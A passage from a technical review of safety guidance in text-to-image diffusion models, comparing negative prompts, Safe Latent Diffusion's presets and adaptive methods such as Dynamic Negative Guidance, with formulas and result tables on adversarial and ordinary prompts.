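Here λ is a separate setting, so the protection can be strong even when the user's prompt has no extra guidance. Chang, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models*, give a fuller version that also guides the user's prompt:

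guided prediction = unconditional + s × (conditional − unconditional) − λ × (negative − unconditional)

When λ = s − 1, the unconditional terms cancel and this becomes the standard formula. For any other λ, the unconditional prediction has a nonzero weight, so the standard formula cannot produce the same combination.

| Formula and settings | Conditional | Negative | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
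| Standard, s = 7.5 | 7.5 | −6.5 | 0 |
| Separate weight, s = 7.5, λ = 7.5 | 7.5 | −7.5 | 1 |
| Separate weight, s = 7.5, λ = 20 | 7.5 | −20 | 13.5 |
| Separate weight, s = 1, λ = 7.5 | 1 | −7.5 | 7.5 |

The separate weight matters most against very explicit prompts. For the 95% prompt above, the idealised odds at s = 7.5 still strongly favour a harmful image under the standard formula. With a separate weight and a 5% baseline, the odds become even at λ of about 8, and by λ = 10 almost every image is safe. Real models will change less abruptly, but the negative prompt can still outweigh the explicit prompt, which is impossible with the standard formula in this case.

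Strengths reported in different papers can't be compared unless both papers state their formulas. A "scale of 7.5" might mean a protective weight of 6.5 that is tied to the prompt, or a weight of 7.5 with some other value of s. Within the paper by Chang and colleagues, one formula measures the strength of the user's prompt from the unconditional prediction and another measures it from the conditional one, so the same number means s in the first and s − 1 in the second. Equal values of λ don't guarantee equal effects either, because λ multiplies the difference between the negative and unconditional predictions, and the size of that difference depends on the model and the words in the negative prompt.

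Running times suggest which formula a researcher used, because the standard one needs two predictions per step and the separate-weight one needs three. In tests by Chang and colleagues, a picture took 8.0 seconds without a negative prompt and 12.0 with one, the 50% increase that a third prediction should cause. In tests by Choi and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 3.20 seconds either way, while methods that need a third prediction took about 4.8. Choi and colleagues therefore probably used the standard formula for their negative-prompt results, although their paper defines the separate-weight one. However, one result suggests the opposite. With the same sampler, both papers report an attack success rate of 29.8% for negative prompts on P4D, a set of adversarial prompts, and Chang and colleagues obtained theirs with λ = 7.5. On another set, the papers report different rates, 14.1% and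 20.4%. This kind of uncertainty is one reason why published rankings of negative prompts against other defences conflict.

### When a negative prompt takes effect

Both formulas apply the negative prompt at every step, but its effect varies from step to step. Ban and colleagues studied this in Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 sampling steps, using cross-attention maps, which show the parts of the picture that the network associates with each word. When the user's prompt mentioned a woman with glasses, the word "glasses" matched the woman's head within the first four steps. When "glasses" was in the negative prompt instead, it matched the head only at about the eighth step.

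They attribute the delay to how guidance works. The network processes the two prompts separately, and their effects combine only when one prediction is subtracted from the other. The negative prompt contains no information about where the user's prompt will put the face, so it can't target the glasses until the noisy picture contains something like a face.

To measure the delay, Ban and colleagues compared how strongly the network responded to the unwanted word and to the most closely related word in the user's prompt, using ten pairs of prompts and ten seeds. For objects, the relative response to the unwanted word peaked at step 5. For adjectives such as "rusty", it levelled off at about step 10, after the object had formed. Nudity is arguably closer to an adjective, since it describes a figure that must form first. A safety prompt may therefore also take effect later, though Ban and colleagues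 did not test this.

They also propose that a negative prompt deletes an object because the negative prediction contains the same object in the same place, so subtracting it cancels the object. In one successful example, the negative prompt reached the location of a potted plant between steps 4 and 7. In a failed one, it reached the right corner of the picture only at step 8, when the object was nearly complete, and changed little more than fine details.

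A negative prompt can also produce the object it is meant to exclude. In some examples, the image had no glasses without a negative prompt, but using "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps made them appear. Ban and colleagues call this reverse activation. They propose that subtracting an object's shape from a plain background early in sampling leaves an inverted trace of that shape, which the network's own prediction then starts to fill in. They measured this shift for five prompt pairs. They also suggest that the tendency persists after the negative prompt is removed because successive predictions are up to 99.5% similar over the first 25 steps. The push at each step is proportional to s − 1 in the standard formula, so the effect might be stronger at high scales, though this too is untested.

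*VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) uses the same effects to produce unexpected shapes, adding negative prompts during sampling to steer images away from conventional designs. Such shapes are a hazard when negative prompts are used for safety, especially if a service adds "nudity" as a negative prompt to requests that would never have produced any. Keeping the negative prompt active for the whole run should reduce the risk, because the glasses appeared only when the negative prompt was stopped early.

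Ban and colleagues varied the step at which the negative prompt began and counted how many consecutive steps it needed to remove an object. It needed about ten steps when it began at the first step and about four when it began at the sixth. When it began after step 11, it no longer worked, presumably because the shape of the picture was settled. They therefore chose steps 5 to 15 as their default and tested this window on 1,000 captions from each of six datasets, with five seeds per caption. They used the vision model GPT-4V to list the objects in each picture and then judge whether a second run had removed a chosen one.

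Applying a negative prompt at every step removed the object in 63% of cases, while applying it only from steps 5 to 15 removed it in 54%. The caption to the results reverses these figures, but the reported relative success of 85% fits only this reading. Human judges put the removal rates at 80% and 65%, respectively. GPT-4V rated the image from the shorter window closer to the original in 83% of comparisons. This is a good trade-off for image editing. For safety, losing between a tenth and a fifth of the successful removals is a serious drawback, and even the full run left the object in place in at least one case out of five. The tests also used ordinary objects in harmless captions, and nobody was trying to defeat the removal.

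*VSF* (2025), which presents a form of negative guidance for models with very few sampling steps, counted only three studies of negative guidance that changes during sampling.

### What a fixed weight costs

A static negative prompt uses the same words and weight at every step and for every request. A large weight distorts pictures that would have been safe anyway, while adversarial prompts can overcome a small one. Chang and colleagues measured both problems in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by varying λ. They tested safety on three sets of adversarial prompts (Ring-A-Bell, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk) and quality on pictures generated from 100 ordinary captions.

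| Weight λ of the static negative prompt | Unsafe, Ring-A-Bell | Unsafe, P4D | Unsafe, UnlearnDiffAtk | CLIP score, ordinary captions | FID, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 96% | 96% | 70% | 0.312 | – |
| 7.5 | 20% | 30% | 20% | 0.313 | 107 |
| 15 | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0.296 | 136 |
| 20 | 2.5% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.277 | 153 |

Raising the guidance scale from 7.5 to 15 removes most of the remaining unsafe pictures, and prompt adherence starts to fall. The next increase lowers the unsafe rate by a few percentage points at most and reduces adherence more than the previous one did. The small rise in unsafe pictures for Ring-A-Bell at λ = 20 is probably due to chance, since it amounts to a handful of pictures.

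The FID values in the table are unreliable because a hundred pictures are far too few for a stable FID. The table also gives no value for the unprotected model, which suggests that its own pictures were the reference, as in the paper by Choi and colleagues. If so, a high FID would mean that the negative prompt changed the pictures, but they may still be good. The fall in CLIP score is better evidence that the negative prompt made the pictures worse, because it shows that they follow their captions less closely.

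This sweep changes only λ, so it does not show what happens when a user raises s with a standard negative prompt. Raising s would also increase the weight on the caption, which might protect adherence but would give an adversarial prompt more weight too.

Choi and colleagues plotted the same trade-off for static negative prompts, comparing the CLIP score on ordinary captions with the attack success rate averaged over three adversarial sets. The static prompts lowered the attack success rate mainly through uniformly strong guidance, which often made the pictures match their captions less well. At one setting, reported in the paper's main results, the average attack success rate fell from 82% to 32%, while the CLIP score (multiplied by 100) fell from 31.1 to 30.5. On PartiPrompts, a benchmark of 1,632 varied prompts, the CLIP score fell from 31.4 to 30.8.

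Results varied widely between attacks around the 32% average. With the negative prompt, 18% of the pictures for UnlearnDiffAtk were still unsafe, as were 45% for MMA-Diffusion, an attack designed to get past safety filters. Violence was harder to suppress than nudity. With the negative prompt "Bleeding, Blood, Gun, Weapon, Wounded", Q16 flagged 63% to 76% of pictures on three versions of Ring-A-Bell, compared with 96% to 99% without it. Q16 has too few false alarms to explain rates this high. Some of the flagged pictures may show violence that the five words do not cover.

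The choice of words mattered less for nudity. Choi and colleagues chose their seven terms by checking which ones matched pictures made from P4D and MMA-Diffusion prompts, two of their three test sets, which could have made the results look better than they should. But when they replaced the terms with eight keywords from the chatbot Grok, the static prompt did slightly better on all three sets, with 33% unsafe on P4D, 18% on UnlearnDiffAtk and 42% on MMA-Diffusion.

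Negative prompts harm innocent pictures because the formula applies them whether or not the unwanted content is present. For a prompt about a bowl of fruit, the negative prediction for "nudity" still differs from the unconditional one. Subtracting the difference pushes the picture away from everything the network associates with the word, probably including people, skin tones and a photographic style.

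Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, isolated the problem in a two-dimensional example, where clusters of points stood for wanted and unwanted pictures. They guided samples with a constant weight, in the same form as the standard negative prompt. Weak guidance left samples near the unwanted clusters, and strong guidance drove them into regions where the wanted data were sparse. When a model planned paths through a maze, with the walls as the unwanted region, weak guidance let some paths cross the walls and strong guidance made the paths less varied. No constant weight solved both problems, even though in the two-dimensional tests they had trained a separate model for the unwanted region. Better wording of the negative prompt alone is therefore unlikely to remove the trade-off.

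Both failures can occur with the same prompt. For example, the adversarial sets include a prompt for an underwear advertisement, which legitimately shows a lot of skin. According to *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), guidance that depends on one description of unsafe content becomes unreliable when harmful and harmless features overlap like this. It may leave unsafe content in the picture or suppress so much that the picture no longer fits the prompt.

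A negative prompt can also fail because the model no longer responds to its wording. Concept erasure changes a model's weights so that it stops rendering a concept on request, and a developer might reasonably add a negative prompt as a second layer of defence. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that an erased model has learned to ignore phrases such as "Sexual Acts", even in the negative prompt. If the model treats such a phrase as an empty prompt, the negative prediction equals the unconditional one and the formula reduces to ordinary guidance. The user's prompt still has its full weight of s, so the negative prompt does nothing to stop an adversarial prompt that gets around the erasure. The paper proposes searching each erased model for a numerical input that still evokes the concept and using that in the negative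 prompt instead of words.

### Letting a vision model choose the negative prompt

Chang and colleagues tried to avoid damaging harmless pictures by adding a negative prompt only when a picture seems to need one. Sampling starts with the user's prompt alone. At ten of the 50 steps, most of them early, their program estimates the finished picture from the current noisy one and passes it to Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can describe images. Qwen2.5-VL names any inappropriate content, such as "Buttocks", and the program uses that output as the negative prompt until the next check. The first check comes after about five steps, when the estimates are still blurred, but Chang and colleagues found that the vision model could already recognise objects in them.

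At equal weights, the vision model's negative prompts were less safe than a static prompt. At λ = 7.5, half of the Ring-A-Bell and P4D pictures were unsafe, compared with 20% and 30% for the static prompt. But the vision model's prompts allowed much higher weights without the usual damage to ordinary images. At λ = 20, the unsafe rates were 1% on Ring-A-Bell, 11% on P4D and 9% on UnlearnDiffAtk, and the CLIP score on ordinary captions was 0.311, almost the same as without protection. The static prompt reached that level of adherence only at λ = 7.5, where its unsafe rates were 20% to 30%. FID stayed between 8 and 15, probably because the vision model flagged nothing in most ordinary pictures and left them nearly unchanged.

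A static prompt was still safer, but it reduced image quality. Its unsafe rate on P4D was 5% at λ = 15, while the vision model's prompts had a rate of 9% even at λ = 25. The checks also raised the time per picture from 8 seconds to almost 30. Chang and colleagues still had to set λ by hand, and their results depended heavily on it, whereas other methods adjust the weight from step to step.

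## Safe Latent Diffusion: guidance away from an unsafe concept

A standard negative prompt replaces the empty prompt with a description of unwanted content. Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2023, keeps the empty prompt and adds the description separately. At every step, the network makes a safety prediction from this description, called the safety concept, in addition to the usual conditional and unconditional noise predictions. The sampler subtracts part of the difference between the safety prediction and the unconditional one. The method needs no retraining, but the extra prediction increases computing time by about half. "Latent" refers to the compressed version of a picture on which Stable Diffusion works.

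The safety concept is a list of 20 terms, including "hate", "violence", "nudity", "drug use", "theft" and "cruelty". Schramowski and colleagues modelled it on the content policies of services such as OpenAI's image generator DALL-E and used the same list for every category of harm. Whoever runs the model can add or remove terms. Schramowski and colleagues also warn that reversing the guidance would make the model generate mainly inappropriate images.

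### The algorithm step by step

The formula adds one term to ordinary guidance:

guided prediction = unconditional + s × (conditional − unconditional − safety term)

Leaving momentum aside for the moment, the safety term is

safety term = weight × (safety − unconditional)

Each prediction is a grid of thousands of numbers, or elements, and the sampler computes a separate weight for each element. It first subtracts the safety prediction from the conditional prediction. If the difference is at or above a threshold, the weight is 0 and that element gets ordinary guidance. If the difference is below the threshold, the weight is the difference's absolute value times a setting called the safety scale, capped at 1. The paper writes the threshold as λ, which is unrelated to the λ used earlier for the strength of a negative prompt.

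The paper's printed equation contradicts this description of the cap. It gives the weight as max(1, scaled difference), so every active weight would be at least 1. With a difference of 0.1 and a safety scale of 1,000, the weight would be 100, and the sampler would then multiply it by s. The paper's text instead describes a weight that is clipped to avoid image artefacts, so a larger safety scale only brings more elements up to 1. The code matches the text. The paper refers readers to Hugging Face's Diffusers library for its implementation, and the port of that pipeline in MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion* caps the scaled difference at 1. The equation should therefore be min(1, scaled difference).

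The earlier numerical example shows what the threshold does. For one element, the conditional prediction is 0.30, the unconditional prediction is 0.20 and the safety prediction is 0.28, so the conditional prediction exceeds the safety prediction by 0.02. With a threshold of 0.01, this difference is too large for safety guidance to apply, so the weight is 0 and ordinary guidance at s = 7.5 gives 0.95. With a threshold of 0.025 and a safety scale of 2,000, safety guidance applies, and the cap reduces the scaled difference from 40 to a weight of 1. The safety term is then 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08, and the result is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.08) = 0.35.

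The comparison depends on the sign of the numbers, although an upward change in an element is no safer than a downward one. If all three predictions in the example were negative (−0.30, −0.20 and −0.28), the difference would be −0.02. This is below both thresholds, so the element would get the full safety push with either one. The mask is meant to select the elements in which the prompt steers towards the unsafe concept. But when the concept pulls an element's value up, the mask switches off if the prompt pulls it up further, and stays on if the prompt pulls it down. This flaw may be one reason why settings with low thresholds leave many unsafe pictures.

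The cap would also remove the protection for a prompt that copies the safety concept word for word, because the conditional and safety predictions would be identical and every weight would be 0.

Two more settings control when and how the safety term acts. During a warm-up period, the sampler leaves the safety term out so that the picture's composition can form. Longer warm-ups change the composition less. Momentum then strengthens the push on elements that the safety term keeps moving in the same direction:

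safety term = weight × (safety − unconditional) + momentum scale × running average

new running average = β × old average + (1 − β) × safety term

The running average builds up during the warm-up, before the sampler starts using the safety term. If an element's basic push stays constant, the safety term settles at that push divided by (1 − momentum scale). A momentum scale of 0.3 therefore makes the term 43% larger than the basic push, and a scale of 0.5 makes it twice as large. Schramowski and colleagues found that momentum scales above 0.5 were likely to produce significant artefacts.

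### Four configurations

Schramowski and colleagues combined these settings into four presets.

| Preset | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold | Momentum scale | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The Weak preset usually removes superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries. It may suppress nudity in clearly pornographic images but leave it in oil paintings. For prompts that would otherwise produce a nude figure, Medium tended to produce a bikini, while Strong and Max added progressively more clothing. Max's settings fall outside the paper's recommended ranges of 0 to 0.03 for the threshold, 100 to 3,000 for the safety scale and 5 to 20 for the warm-up steps. Schramowski and colleagues intended Max for sensitive uses, such as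 services for children, and recommended running Stable Diffusion's safety checker as well.

Weak's warm-up leaves the first 30% of a 50-step run unprotected. In tests by Ban and colleagues, a negative prompt no longer removed objects if it began after step 11 of 30, or 37% of the way through. Weak therefore starts close to the point where it is too late to intervene, and it has no momentum to make up for the lost steps.

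The presets set the warm-up as a fixed number of steps, so their effect also depends on the length of the run. Medium applies the safety term only after ten steps, so a fast sampler that finishes in eight would never apply it. Schramowski and colleagues advise keeping the warm-up to at most half of the run, but users who shorten a run have to adjust the preset themselves.

According to Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* documentation, the pipeline defaults to the Medium safety settings and a guidance scale of 7.5. Hugging Face has since deprecated the pipeline and no longer tests or changes it, though it still works.

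### How the guidance scale changes the safety push

The safety term is inside the bracket that s multiplies. Multiplying out the bracket gives

guided prediction = unconditional + s × (conditional − unconditional) − s × safety term

The guidance scale s therefore multiplies the push toward the user's prompt and the push away from the unsafe concept by the same factor. Lowering s from 7.5 to 2 divides both by 3.75, so their ratio stays the same at any given step. With a standard negative prompt, the same change divides the protective weight by 6.5. The balance can still shift over a whole run, because a different s changes the noisy image at the next step, which changes the predictions and the mask.

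Despite its name, the safety scale hardly affects the strength of the protection above a certain point. Raising it from 1,000 to 2,000 only halves the difference at which an element's weight reaches 1, from 0.001 to 0.0005. Raising the guidance scale s from 7.5 to 15, by contrast, doubles the safety push on every active element. A user who changes s to match the prompt more closely therefore also changes the strength of the safety guidance.

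At s = 1, the formula gives the conditional prediction minus the safety term, so some protection should remain. In MindSpore Lab's code, however, a guidance scale of 1 or less switches off safety guidance along with ordinary guidance. The program gives a warning, but only about the safety checker, which is a separate component.

Because the safety push scales with s, its strength varied from prompt to prompt if Schramowski and colleagues kept I2P's recorded guidance scales for the protected runs. The pictures that illustrate the threshold and the warm-up use s = 15, which gives twice the push of the software's default. None of the paper's result tables varies s, so they don't show how the guidance scale affects the protected model's unsafe rate.

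Later researchers have not all kept the safety term inside the bracket. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, subtract theirs after ordinary guidance:

guided prediction = unconditional + s × (conditional − unconditional) − κ × a × unsafe direction

κ is a fixed constant, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that a small trained network chooses during sampling. The unsafe direction contains only elements in which the prompt and the unsafe concept push the same way, which avoids the sign problem in the older mask. Its size in each element is the smaller of the two pushes. Where the prompt's push is smaller, the net push towards unsafe content is (s − κa) × (conditional − unconditional). A higher guidance scale therefore leaves more of the prompt's push unless κ rises too, whereas in Safe Latent Diffusion the correction grows with the guidance scale.

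Han and Lee describe Safe Latent Diffusion as fixed guidance that ignores the current state of the image. This is only partly fair, because the settings stay fixed throughout the run but the mask depends on the predictions at each step.

### The relation to negative prompts

Suppose the mask is fully on, so that every element has a weight of 1, and leave out momentum. The safety term is then simply safety − unconditional. Substituting this into the formula gives

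guided prediction = unconditional + s × (conditional − unconditional − safety + unconditional)

= unconditional + s × (conditional − safety)

A standard negative prompt with the same text, as derived earlier, gives

guided prediction = safety + s × (conditional − safety)

The results of a negative prompt and a fully active mask differ only by unconditional − safety, which s does not multiply. In the numerical example, the negative prompt gives 0.43 and the fully active mask gives 0.35, while ordinary guidance gives 0.95. Almost every element falls below Max's threshold of 1.0, and Max's large safety scale raises weights to 1 for differences as small as 0.0002. This explains why Schramowski and colleagues found that Max often changes pictures about as much as a negative prompt does.

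Momentum makes Max stronger than this comparison implies. If the push towards the safety concept stays steady, the safety term settles at twice the size it would have without momentum. The table gives the resulting weights at s = 7.5.

| Method | Conditional | Safety concept | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard negative prompt | 7.5 | −6.5 | 0 |
| Mask fully on, no momentum | 7.5 | −7.5 | 1 |
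| Mask fully on, Max's momentum at its limit | 7.5 | −15 | 8.5 |

In a real run, the guidance away from the safety concept changes from step to step, so its weight is probably between 7.5 and 15 for most of the run.

The idealised odds formula shows how much momentum could matter. Suppose that at s = 1 a prompt produces unsafe pictures 95% of the time, a safety concept 90% and an empty prompt 5%. At s = 7.5, the formula gives an unsafe share of 99.96% with a negative prompt, 93% with the mask fully on but no momentum, and practically zero with momentum at its limit. Without momentum, the share is only 19% at s = 2, so raising the scale makes this prompt less safe, whereas with momentum it makes the prompt safer. Real models won't follow these figures closely, but the comparison suggests that momentum is an important part of Max's advantage.

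Schramowski and colleagues give another reason to prefer their method, which is that users can still enter negative prompts of their own. The code undermines this advantage at the strongest setting. A user's negative prompt replaces the empty prompt everywhere in the formula, including in the safety term. With the mask fully on and no momentum, the formula becomes

guided prediction = user's negative + s × (conditional − safety)

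The sampler no longer pushes away from the content that the user wanted to avoid, and gives it a small positive weight instead. Momentum raises that weight towards 8.5, which may move the image towards the unwanted content. In the weaker presets, this affects only the elements that the mask selects. Determining how visible the effect is would require an experiment.

### Results on I2P

Schramowski and colleagues (2023) tested the presets on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with all 4,703 I2P prompts. They generated ten images per prompt, or about 47,000 for each configuration, and counted an image as unsafe if Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. For comparison, they also tested a negative prompt that used the text of the safety concept.

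| Category | No protection | Negative prompt | Weak | Medium | Strong | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40% | 18% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| Harassment | 34% | 16% | 24% | 17% | 13% | 9% |
| Violence | 43% | 24% | 36% | 23% | 17% | 14% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 16% | 27% | 16% | 10% | 7% |
| Sexual | 35% | 12% | 23% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| Shocking | 52% | 28% | 41% | 30% | 20% | 13% |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 14% | 23% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
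| Overall | 39% | 18% | 29% | 19% | 13% | 9% |

Each stronger preset lowers the unsafe rate in every category, and Max cuts the overall rate by more than three-quarters. Violence is harder to suppress than sexual content. Max cuts the rate by about two-thirds for violent prompts, from 43% to 14%, and by more than four-fifths for sexual prompts, from 35% to 6%.

Schramowski and colleagues conclude that negative prompts protect less well than their method, but the table supports this only for Strong and Max. The negative prompt did much better than Weak in every category and about as well as Medium, with an overall rate of 18% against Medium's 19%. Medium is the software's default, so a user who accepts the defaults gets roughly the protection of a negative prompt but needs more computation. Medium does change the picture less, because it waits ten steps and leaves many elements alone, while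 a negative prompt acts on every element from the beginning.

Some of the images the detectors flag are false alarms. Schramowski and colleagues infer a 9% false-alarm rate from the Max results. At that rate, and if the detectors miss nothing, the true unsafe rates are about 33% without protection, 10% with the negative prompt, 22% for Weak, 11% for Medium and 4% for Strong. Max's rate is zero by construction. The 9% estimate is circular, because it assumes that almost everything still flagged under Max is harmless, which is what the experiment was meant to test. Running the detectors on images made from harmless captions would give an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate.

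The results for the worst prompts also raise doubts about this assumption. Among 25 prompts, the expected share of flagged images for the worst prompt fell from 96% without protection to 72% with Strong and 60% with Max. If false alarms affected 9% of images at random, the worst of 25 prompts would have only about 30% of its ten images flagged. The flagged images under Max must therefore cluster on certain prompts. Some subjects may regularly trigger false alarms from Q16, or some prompts may regularly get past the protection. Schramowski and colleagues noticed a large rise in the variance of this measure and took it as a sign of many outliers.

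The repeated "<country> body" test is less prone to false alarms because it counts only exposed genitalia found by NudeNet. Under the Strong preset, the average share of nude images over 50 countries fell from 35% to 9.25%, and Japan's fell from over 75% to 12%. Countries with high rates before still tended to have high rates afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.52, so the protection reduced the model's bias but did not remove it.

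### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Schramowski and colleagues repeated the I2P experiment with Stable Diffusion 2.0. This model has a different text encoder, and its developers had filtered sexual material out of its training images.

| Model and prompts | No protection | Weak | Medium | Strong | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, sexual | 29% | 18% | 12% | 8% | 5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, violence | 44% | 34% | 26% | 19% | 14% |
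| Stable Diffusion 2.0, overall | 40% | 28% | 20% | 13% | 10% |

Without safety guidance, filtering lowered the rate for sexual prompts from 35% to 29% and hardly changed the rate for violence, which the filter did not target. Safety guidance on the unfiltered model worked far better, lowering the rate for sexual prompts to 6% at the Max setting. Filtering helped more with the ambiguous country prompts, where it cut nudity from 36% to 12%, and adding safety guidance lowered it to 6%.

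Safety guidance works only if the model has learned to represent the unsafe concept, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all inappropriate material from the training data. Stable Diffusion 2.0 doesn't show the loss of control they feared, since the presets work about as well on it as on version 1.4. But its developers filtered only the images and used a text encoder trained on unfiltered data, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a model trained without any such content.

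### The cost to ordinary pictures

To measure quality, Schramowski and colleagues generated pictures from 30,000 ordinary captions and compared them with real photographs.

| Preset | FID (lower is better) | CLIP distance (lower is better) | Raters judging quality equal or better | Raters judging match to prompt equal or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 14.43 | 0.75 | – | – |
| Weak | 15.81 | 0.75 | 63.7% | 60.9% |
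| Medium | 16.90 | 0.75 | 62.4% | 59.5% |
| Strong | 18.28 | 0.76 | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| Max | 18.76 | 0.76 | 63.6% | 60.6% |

FID worsened with each increase in protection, by 30% in total. CLIP distance, which measures how poorly an image matches its caption, barely changed.

The last two columns come from a study with paid raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Three raters judged each pair of pictures, made from the same prompt with and without safety guidance. They could prefer either picture or say that they were indifferent. The prompts came from DrawBench, a general benchmark for image generators. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that users slightly prefer the pictures made with safety guidance.

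The percentages in the table don't establish a preference for the protected pictures, because they count indifferent raters as favoring them. If 27% of raters were indifferent and the rest split evenly, the table would show 63.5%. The fuller breakdown gives some evidence of a preference, since as the guidance became stronger, fewer raters were indifferent about image quality and more preferred the protected picture. Schramowski and colleagues suggest that strong guidance makes pictures more cheerful, giving happy pets as an example. If so, the safety guidance was changing pictures that had nothing unsafe in them, although in a way that people liked.

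### What 2026 work built on the method reports

Ordinary users wrote the prompts in I2P. Later researchers have also tested Safe Latent Diffusion on adversarial prompts, where it does much worse. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) presents an add-on that uses the three predictions already available at each step. Based on these, it adds a further correction, adds a milder one that spares the prompt's own direction, or leaves Safe Latent Diffusion's step unchanged. The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps, and an image counted as unsafe if NudeNet gave nudity a probability above 0.6.

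| Adversarial prompts | No protection | Safe Latent Diffusion | With the add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts) | 80% | 48% | 9% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk (116 prompts) | 81% | 63% | 6% |
| MMA-Diffusion (1,000 prompts) | 96% | 88% | 17% |

The original Safe Latent Diffusion method stopped hardly any MMA-Diffusion attacks. The tests followed its released pipeline. If they used the default settings, these figures are for the Medium preset at s = 7.5, and the Strong or Max preset would have done better.

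The original method also reduced image quality more than it had in the 2023 experiment. It raised FID on ordinary captions from 25.0 to 36.5 and lowered the CLIP score from 31.4 to 29.3, whereas in 2023 even Max raised FID by only 4.3. The two studies used different samplers and numbers of pictures, both of which affect FID, though each compared protected and unprotected models under the same conditions. The add-on lowered FID to 32.7 but also lowered the CLIP score slightly, to 28.7.

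On CoPro, a set of prompts covering seven categories of harm, the differences were smaller. Q16 flagged 22% of the unprotected model's images, 17% with Safe Latent Diffusion and 13% with the add-on. Human raters flagged 18% with Safe Latent Diffusion and 12% with the add-on, close to Q16's results.

Using a single safety concept may be another weakness. *When Safety Collides* (2026) compares the safety directions for different categories of harm, where each direction is the difference between the prediction for a harmful category and the prediction for the user's prompt. The directions diverged persistently between categories, across prompts and at every sampling stage compared. One list of 20 terms produces only one safety prediction, which may be a compromise between the directions that would suit violence and nudity separately. Because s multiplies the whole safety term, raising the guidance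 scale would make that term larger without improving its direction.

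## Safety guidance whose strength changes during sampling

Adaptive methods try to avoid the trade-off of a fixed negative-prompt weight by recomputing the weight at each sampling step. They estimate how strongly the partly generated image shows the unwanted content and correct only as much as that estimate requires. Harmless prompts then get little or no correction, so developers can use much stronger corrections for the rest.

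The vision model that Chang and colleagues used to write negative prompts can make such an estimate, but it more than tripled the time per picture. The text-to-image network itself can provide one with less computation, since it can already predict noise from the user's prompt, an empty prompt and a negative prompt. If the prediction from the user's prompt is close to the one from the negative prompt, the picture is probably heading towards the unwanted content. This check takes one extra run of the network per step.

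### Dynamic Negative Guidance

Dynamic Negative Guidance, which Koulischer (2024) introduced, starts from the pictures that a protected model ought to produce. It multiplies the probability of each picture by the chance that the picture lacks the unwanted content:

p(x | prompt) × (1 − p(unwanted | x))

A picture that certainly shows the content gets no weight, and a picture that certainly lacks it keeps its full weight. Unlike the ideal distribution for ordinary guidance, this one keeps its form when noise is added. The distribution of noisy pictures is the ordinary one for the prompt multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the unwanted content given the noisy picture and the prompt. Taking the gradient of its logarithm gives the prediction that the sampler should use:

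guided prediction = conditional − [p / (1 − p)] × (joint − conditional)

The joint prediction uses the prompt and the unwanted concept together. The weight p / (1 − p) is the odds that the unwanted content is present. It is near 0 when p is near 0, 1 at p = 0.5, and 99 at p = 0.99. Koulischer's version for models with prompts replaces the joint prediction with the negative one, which gives the standard negative prompt formula with the odds in place of s − 1. Using a standard negative prompt at s = 7.5 is therefore equivalent to assuming an 87% probability of unwanted content at every step, even when the prompt asks for a bowl of fruit.

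To estimate p, the program starts with an assumed prior probability and updates it during sampling. A sampler that adds fresh noise draws each new state from a bell curve centred on the network's estimate, so the program can calculate how likely the steps so far were under the joint prediction and under the conditional prediction alone. It multiplies the prior by the ratio of these likelihoods.

The weight becomes very sensitive to small changes in p as p approaches 1. Raising the estimate by half a percentage point increases the weight by 2% at p = 0.5 but doubles it at p = 0.99. A real network's predictions may also be inconsistent with each other, so the estimate of p can reach or exceed 1. With a prior of 0.1, a likelihood ratio of 9.9 gives a weight of 99, a ratio of 10 gives an infinite weight, and a higher ratio gives a negative weight, which would push the image towards the unwanted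 content. Practical versions therefore limit p.

Choi and colleagues argue that free-text prompts make the estimate even harder. "Not a cat" means one of the other classes when there is a fixed list of labels, but "not nudity" describes no single kind of picture, so the probability has no clear reference point. They tried Koulischer's version in Stable Diffusion and found little benefit. They then approximated the joint prediction as conditional + negative − unconditional, which turns the method into the separate-weight formula for negative prompts, with a λ that changes at each step.

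Even then, p was rarely close to 1 and the weight stayed near 0 until they raised a temperature setting. The table gives their results for nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Temperature | Unsafe, P4D | Unsafe, UnlearnDiffAtk | Unsafe, MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score (×100), ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 44% | 73% | 31.27 |
| 1.0 | 33% | 30% | 26% | 31.01 |
| 1.5 | 23% | 18% | 14% | 30.79 |
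| 2.0 | 13% | 7% | 8% | 30.53 |

Higher temperatures made the model safer but often left ordinary pictures oversaturated or blurred. Capping the weight reduced both this damage and the protection. On MMA-Diffusion, the unsafe rate was 14% with a cap of 100, 26% with 75 and 39% with 50. Weights above 75 correspond to p above about 0.987, so a large part of the protection against this attack came from the range where the formula is least reliable.

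### Concept Removal Guidance

Choi and colleagues replace the probability with a score they call concept presence. They define it as the average, over the pictures that a prompt would produce, of the log-probability that a picture shows the unwanted concept. Bayes' rule turns this into a difference, apart from a constant that is the same for every prompt:

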